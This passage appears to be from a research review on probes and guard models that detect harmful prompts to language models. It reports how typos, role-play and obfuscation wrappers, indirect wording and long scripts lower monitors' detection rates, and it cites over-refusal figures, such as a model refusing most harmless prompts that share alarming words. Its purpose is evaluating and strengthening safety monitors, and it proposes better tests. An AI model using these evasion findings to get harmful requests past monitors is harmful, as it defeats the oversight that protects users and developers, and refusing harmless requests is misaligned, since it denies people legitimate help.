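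Llorente-Saguer uses a measure called effective AUROC, which replaces any value below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.10 would become 0.90. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction contains information, and he applies the reversal only to methods that don't learn from labels. But a developer can't use the test labels to decide whether a deployed probe's high scores indicate harmful or harmless content.

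### Typing errors

Probes can also be sensitive to changes that barely affect a prompt's vocabulary or purpose. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added common typing errors to prompts, changing 3.3 characters on average. The errors included typos in up to two words, a wrong capital letter and different final punctuation. They trained a last-token probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets.

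| Method | Recall at 1% false alarms, clean prompts | Recall at 1% false alarms, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Probe trained on prompts with typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Probe that reads the end of an added suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The original probe still ranked the prompts almost as well, with its AUROC falling only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the scores of many malicious prompts dropped below the strict threshold. Retraining with random combinations of typing errors recovered about 70% of the lost recall.

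Adding a suffix to the prompt worked better because typos mainly affect nearby activations. A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but about ten tokens later the rotation was less than 15% as large. The researchers therefore appended a generic 30-token reminder to reflect and answer clearly, trained a new probe to read its last token, and discarded the suffix before the model answered. The suffix adds little computation.

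Pooling over the whole prompt also solved most of the problem. With the same typing errors, attention pooling and MultiMax each lost only 0.5 points of recall. When every second word had a typo, they each lost just under 4 points, while a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8.

Typos changed some of the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of answers from three models to clean and altered prompts, and judged that the model had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs. With light typing errors, 82% to 96% of the answers were equivalent, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. With a typo in every second word, the range was 50% to 76%, and some refusals turned into compliance. Zenity Labs' blog post about the study, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, attributes an overall figure of 76.6% to the light errors, but in the paper that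 figure covers both levels of error.

The researchers work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and uses probes. The company has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary probes fall short and that its method improves on them, although the researchers have published their code.

The light errors affect very few words, so this is weak evidence about trigger words and better evidence that a last-token probe depends on how a prompt ends. A wrapper that continues after the request changes the ending far more than a missing question mark does, which may help explain why Doda's probes scored high at the embedded request and low at the last token.

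### Evidence that activations reflect purpose

Wang and colleagues argue that models understand harm better than their probes do. When asked directly whether prompts were malicious, three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench). But trigger words alone would probably give good results on these datasets. Asking about the cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been a stronger check.

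A model's own decision to refuse can also depend on vocabulary. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired 150 harmful prompts with harmless ones containing the same sensitive words. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones. A probe that mainly detects an upcoming refusal would make the same mistake. The researchers report that their training method made the model much better at telling the two groups apart, but the method is for training models, not probes.

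Llorente-Saguer offers evidence that does not depend on refusal. He removed final punctuation and calculated a harm direction for each of 12 small models from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. He also tested the directions on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the harmless XSTest questions, which he had not used to fit them. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. AUROC differed by at most 0.003 in versions of the models with the ability to refuse removed.

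*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 between harmful prompts and harmless XSTest questions on six models. This can be consistent with the false alarm rates of 40% to 80% in *False Sense of Security*, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. But the harmful prompts in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* came from different collections than the XSTest questions, so differences in style could have helped separate them. The paper's results show that information predicting harm remains when the dataset changes and when the model no longer refuses, but they don't rule out every shortcut.

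He also found that the harm direction depends on how the activations are pooled. Taking the maximum of each activation entry across the prompt gave a direction about 73° away from the one at the last token, yet both ranked prompts well. So when a probe fails along one direction, another direction in the same layer might still work.

### Pairs that share their words

The most informative comparisons use harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. Here is an invented pair in which even the less welcome purpose is only snooping:

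- "The diary is Anna's, not Ben's. How can Ben read it in secret?"
- "The diary is Ben's, not Anna's. How can Ben read it in secret?"

Consider two prompts that contain exactly the same words the same number of times. In one, Ben wants to read someone else's diary, and in the other he wants some privacy with his own. A word-count classifier gives both prompts the same score whatever its weights are, so it can't separate them. A probe might tell them apart, because the model's attention can carry the owner's name forward to "read", giving that token a different activation in each prompt.

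Training on pairs also removes the incentive to use vocabulary. Write the two activations as a₁ = v + u and a₂ = v − u, where v is the part they share and u the part that depends on purpose. The difference between their scores is

θ·a₁ − θ·a₂ = 2θ·u

The shared part cancels, so a probe can increase the gap only by using u. A probe trained on a single pair could still learn something irrelevant, such as whether "Anna's" comes before "Ben's". Making purpose the only consistent difference would take many pairs with different names, subjects and sentence structures.

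*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest in roughly this way. Besides its 250 harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", XSTest has 200 harmful ones with similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of such contrasts and tested them on an eighth. The four models used had not yet had chat training, so the probes are unlikely to have been detecting a chat model's refusal. Their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's.

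Some of that advantage may come from the language model's broader knowledge of words. If "Python process" never appeared in a text classifier's training data, the classifier has no information that such a process isn't alive, while a language model has learned this from other text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers representing a sentence's meaning, as a stronger baseline that includes such knowledge. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified 79% correctly, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-based methods. But these probes predicted what capabilities a query required, not whether it was harmful.

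Tsatsos also applied his probes to prompts from other sources, including 1,319 from OR-Bench that sound harmful but aren't. The advantage over the text classifiers shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Training on matched pairs evidently did not remove every shortcut, at least with only 450 training prompts.

*The Illusion of Intent* tested Contrastive Intent Probing, a training method designed for pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary. The researchers report that it substantially improved results on such prompts, but describe the experiment as a preliminary pilot study. For deception, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's performance depended mostly on which contrasting instructions were used to create its training data. They conclude that these instruction pairs capture deceptive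 intent rather than specific content, which supports the idea that the contrast in the training data largely determines what a probe learns. None of these experiments trained a harm probe on harmful and harmless versions of the same story.

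## How the tests differ and what a decisive test needs

Tests of probes, like the probes' training data, don't include harmful and harmless versions of the same story. The tests also use such different models, prompts and thresholds that miss rates are rarely comparable across studies.

Two more studies show how much these choices matter. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave probes and guard models the same harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, reported a nearly perfect score for a last-token probe, but only on plain requests. The table compares both studies with the main tests of harm detection.

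| Study | Model | What the monitor reads | Prompt length | Disguise | Harmless prompts in the test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doda | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Last token of the prompt | Short | Role-play and obfuscation templates | XSTest questions without templates | 0.5 |
| Khatri and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, final layer | Short | None | Plain prompts from the same datasets | Likelier of two classes |
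| Karne | Gemma-4-31B | Last token of the request, or all tokens | Short | Softer wording | 10,000 WildChat prompts | Flags 1% of the WildChat prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters | Last token, final layer | Short | None | Harmful prompts with the harm removed, and XSTest | Fixed |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt and answer, one layer | 442 tokens on average | Role-play and refusal suppression | Safe answers to the same attacks | Aims at 5% false alarms, set on 51 cases |
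| He and colleagues | Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters | Prompt and answer, all layers | About 3,000 tokens on average | Human testers' attacks | WildChat and biology conversations | 1% false alarms on the test's own harmless prompts |
| Cunningham and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompt and answer, all layers | Up to 20,000 tokens | Human testers' attacks | WildChat | Refuses 0.1% of WildChat |
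| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All tokens of the prompt, one layer | Under 10,000 tokens, or about 900,000 | Narratives and known jailbreaks, short only | Ordinary requests, short and long, and security questions | Set on short validation prompts |
| *LongGuard* | 13 guard models | Text | 256 to 32,768 words | Not varied | Harmless passages in the same filler | Each guard's own rule |

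Three of the studies score the prompt together with the answer, so their recall isn't comparable with recall on prompts alone.

### Combinations without a test

The next table shows which studies gave a probe each kind of prompt. "Long" means 100,000 tokens or more.

| Kind of prompt | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Most studies | Kramár and colleagues |
| Disguised harmful request | Doda, Karne, Kramár and colleagues | None |
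| Ordinary harmless request | Most studies | Kramár and colleagues |
| Harmless request in the same disguise | Guan and colleagues, but judging answers | None |

The tests don't include harmful requests in long narratives, such as one written into a single scene of a long film script. The Gemini results aren't enough to estimate how many of these a probe would catch. The selected probe caught 97% of the long plain attacks and 58% of the short narratives, so its recall on long narratives could be close to 58% or far below it.

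The missing results for harmless scripts matter just as much, because a probe that flagged every script would block screenwriters who asked for help with a thriller. The harmless scripts also need to be as long as the harmful ones, because several pooling rules produce more false alarms on longer prompts.

The gap is smaller for short prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into the same role-plays, but they compared average activations rather than testing a probe. WildJailbreak also contains disguised harmless prompts, but Khatri and colleagues left them out.

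### A headline score without the disguised prompts

WildJailbreak has 261,000 prompts of four kinds: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. Khatri and colleagues used only the plain ones, about 100,000. They explain that they wanted to classify intent rather than detect jailbreaks.

Their probe is a small neural network with 12.6 million parameters that reads the last token at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When it flagged a prompt, it was right 99.7% of the time, and its recall was 98.5%. F1 combines the two:

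F1 = 2 × 0.997 × 0.985 / (0.997 + 0.985) = 0.991

The abstract reports this result as 99% on WildJailbreak and doesn't mention that the disguised prompts are missing. A reader who knows the dataset by name would probably take the 99% for a score on jailbreaks, especially because the paper lists jailbreak detection among its keywords and describes attackers who use role-play and obfuscation.

The omission could affect the probe's score. If the probe caught 72.2% of disguised requests, as Doda's probe did on the same model, and its precision stayed the same, its F1 would be about 84%. The disguised harmless prompts might also lower its precision.

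Mohammad and Bayazıt reported F1 scores of 92 to 98 on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, a harder test than the one that produced the 99.1. Their training data also came from a different collection, while Khatri and colleagues split one collection at random into training and test prompts, so a probe can benefit from any quirks of the dataset. On two other datasets, their probes' F1 scores were 82.7 and 83.5.

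### Four versions of each request

A decisive test would begin with several hundred harmful requests and put each one into four prompts: short and plain, short and disguised, long and plain, and long and disguised. Using the same requests in all four matters because some are easier to detect than others. Kramár and colleagues report that their long attacks contain different requests from their other test sets. The selected probe missed a smaller share of the long attacks than of the short ones, possibly only because the long set had easier requests.

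The long prompts should also share their surrounding text. Researchers could write a long harmless script and a short scene that contains the request. The scene alone would be the short disguised prompt, and the script with the scene inserted would be the long disguised prompt. For the long plain prompt, they would insert the original request, unchanged, at the same point in the script. The two long prompts would then differ only in how they present the request and in the length the scene adds.

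The choice of filler can affect the result. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* criticises earlier studies of long inputs for changing length and content together, making it impossible to tell which caused a drop in performance. In its own experiments, whitespace lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while neutral text barely harmed retrieval. These results are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ, but they are a reason to use filler that people would actually submit.

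A limit on input length, like the one Guan and colleagues used, does little harm with short texts but could cut the request out of a long one. Researchers should record which tokens contain the request when they build each prompt, because Doda's later search for the requests failed in most of the missed prompts.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary, presented in the same four versions. The false alarm rate on harmless scripts then shows whether the probe responds to the request or to the script.

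Karne found that the form of a request can strongly affect whether a monitor flags it. Karne measured how activations in the guard model Qwen3Guard change on average when a request becomes blunter, then added that change to the activations for indirect harmful requests, leaving their text unaltered. Among requests that the chat model had not refused, the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A change calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so bluntness itself made the guard more likely to flag a request.

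Training can cause false alarms. When Karne trained the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught nearly all the requests that the chat model would answer, but it also began to flag harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed these false alarms. A probe trained on harmful scripts could easily make the same mistake, so a test needs to include harmless scripts to detect it.

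### Several positions

The request should appear at several points in the long prompts, because text before it can change its activations and text after it can't. *LongGuard* describes a simple way to do this. If a request of x words goes into a text of L words, then

words before the request = p × (L − x)

where p is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the rest of the filler follows the request. With a 100-word request, a total of 32,768 words and p at 25%, the request has 8,167 words before it and 24,501 after it.

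A decisive test needs harmless requests in the same positions as harmful ones, because a probe could otherwise, in principle, respond to a request's position rather than its content. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before the code, after it or just before the last repository, but they describe only the first two positions for harmless requests.

Testing every request at five positions makes the long-prompt part of the test take five times as much computation. Researchers could instead choose one position at random for each request. With 400 requests, this would give about 80 per position, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

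### Checking that the request is still harmful

A probe is right not to flag a request that rewriting has made harmless. To avoid counting such cases as probe failures, Kramár and colleagues gave the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training and used its answer as a reference. A rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and an automated grader judged the answer to it at least as harmful as the reference.

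This check works only when the model answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the rewritten request is harmless. A fairer check would give both versions of the request to the model without safety training. It should also cover the requests the probe flagged, since recall depends on them as much as on the misses.

Karne checked both the requests and the answers. Two language models and two people confirmed that the three wordings had the same intent. Gemma-4-31B refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these requests (86%), two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. They judged the answers against the original request, so a vague question couldn't lower the standard.

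The remaining 47 requests might have become harmless, but that would change the result little. The last-token probe missed 270 of the 344 requests, or 78%. Even if all 47 were harmless and among the misses, it would still have missed 223 of 297, or 75%.

### Recording what the model does

The test should also record whether the model complies with each request, because a request the probe misses does less damage if the model refuses it anyway. Karne tried blunt and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, running each version eight times and counting it as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

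| Probe on Gemma-4-31B | Blunt requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, model refuses: flagged | Indirect, model answers: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 94% | 79% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention pooling | 99% | 94% | 45% | 71% | 22% |

Both probes flagged requests the model refused about three times as often as requests it answered. AUROC barely reflected this difference, since it was still 0.91 and 0.92 for the indirect requests. Attention pooling offered almost no advantage on these requests, as might be expected when the wording has changed and there is no filler to ignore.

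These requests had no role-play or long script around them. When a probe fails on a wrapped request, the cause could be the added text or the change to the request itself. In this test, only the wording changed. A decisive test could include indirect requests as another kind of disguise.

### A threshold from other data

Researchers should choose the threshold on separate prompts before they see the test results. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by using ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding in their validation set and only coding-related ones in their short test set. Karne set thresholds on harmless WildChat conversations and got similar results when repeating the analysis with a second collection of chats.

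He and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on each test set's own harmless prompts. This is a reasonable way to compare probes, but it hides any change in the false alarm rate between kinds of prompt. For example, the 20-head MultiMax probe on Gemini flagged most of the long harmless prompts when its threshold was set on short ones. Setting the threshold on the long harmless prompts would have fixed its false alarm rate at 1%.

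A developer could still use a separate threshold for long prompts, because the length is known before the probe runs. To set it, the developer would need other long harmless prompts, which should include scripts.

### Separating disguise, length and their combination

Suppose three probes each catch 40% of long disguised requests. The other cells show that the probes fail for different reasons. All the numbers here are invented.

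| Probe | Short, plain | Short, disguised | Long, plain | Long, disguised | Effect of disguise | Effect of length | Extra loss from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 90% | 40% | −50 points | −5 points | 0 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 45% | 40% | −5 points | −50 points | 0 |
| C | 95% | 75% | 85% | 40% | −20 points | −10 points | −25 points |

The effects of disguise and length are the differences from the short plain prompts. If they simply added up, probe C would catch 95 − 20 − 10 = 65% of the long disguised requests. It catches 40%, so the combination costs another 25 points. In general,

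extra change = (long disguised − long plain) − (short disguised − short plain)

Better pooling might fix probe B but would do little for probe A, which first needs to recognise disguised requests. Testing disguise and length separately, as existing studies have done, would not reveal the problem with probe C.

Combining disguise and length can cause an extra loss in recall even if the two don't interact inside the model. Suppose a plain request scores 3 points above the probe's threshold, and a disguise and a long script each lower the score by 2. The probe still flags the request with either one alone, at 1 point above the threshold, but misses it with both, at 1 point below. Recall therefore falls from 100% to zero only when both are present, even though their effects on the score simply add. Publishing the scores as well as the decisions would let other researchers distinguish additive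 effects from an interaction.

A decisive test also needs the same table for the harmless requests. If probe C flagged 38% of the long harmless scripts, its 40% recall on the harmful ones would be almost useless, even if it produced few false alarms on ordinary questions.

### Uncertainty in each cell

With 400 requests, a recall of 40% has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The extra loss from the combination is less certain because it depends on the results in four cells. If those results were independent, the interval for probe C would be about ±8 points with 400 requests and about ±15 with 100. Using the same requests in every cell usually narrows the interval.

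Testing each request at five positions produces 2,000 long prompts, but they are not independent. If the probe gave the same verdict on a request wherever it appeared, the correct interval would still be ±5 points, while treating the prompts as independent would give about ±2. Karne avoided this problem by resampling whole requests, keeping the three wordings of each together. The same method works for positions and for harmless requests that share a script.

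These intervals account only for chance variation. Fixed test sets also overstate how robust a probe is against people who optimise prompts or inputs against it, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not solve this problem.

### How many harmless prompts the test needs

A low false alarm rate takes many prompts to establish, even if the probe makes no mistakes. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, this chance must be at most 5% when r is 0.001:

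n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the test needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or about 4,700 if there is one. In general, if there are no false alarms among n prompts, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 33,132 ordinary short prompts, which is more than enough, but sets of difficult or long harmless prompts are often too small. XSTest has 250 harmless questions, so even a probe that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2% on such questions. The Gemini study had only 812 long harmless prompts. The selected probe flagged 10 of them, a rate of 1.23%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 2.3%. Attention pooling flagged none, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%.

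The test needs 3,000 prompts of each kind, so 3,000 short questions cannot replace 3,000 long scripts. At 900,000 tokens per script, the model would have to process 2.7 billion tokens. The scripts also have to differ from one another. Placing 100 requests in each of 30 scripts would give 3,000 prompts, but if the probe reacts mainly to the script, they would provide little more information than 30 prompts.

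### What the rates mean in use

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a probe has 97% recall and a 1.23% false alarm rate, like the selected Gemini probe on long prompts. A million prompts would contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

| | Number of prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 12,300 |

About one in 128 flags would be correct. If all the harmful prompts were narratives and recall fell to 58%, as it did on the short narratives, there would be 58 correct flags, and the number of false flags would stay the same.

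The share of harmful prompts is an assumption, and most real prompts are much shorter. The same probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would still give about 7,000 false alarms per million. That could be acceptable if a flag only sends the prompt to a second model, which would have to read about 1% of the traffic. But the flags would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

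For half the flags to be correct at 97% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 31,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, roughly 38 times the number of long harmless prompts in the Gemini study.
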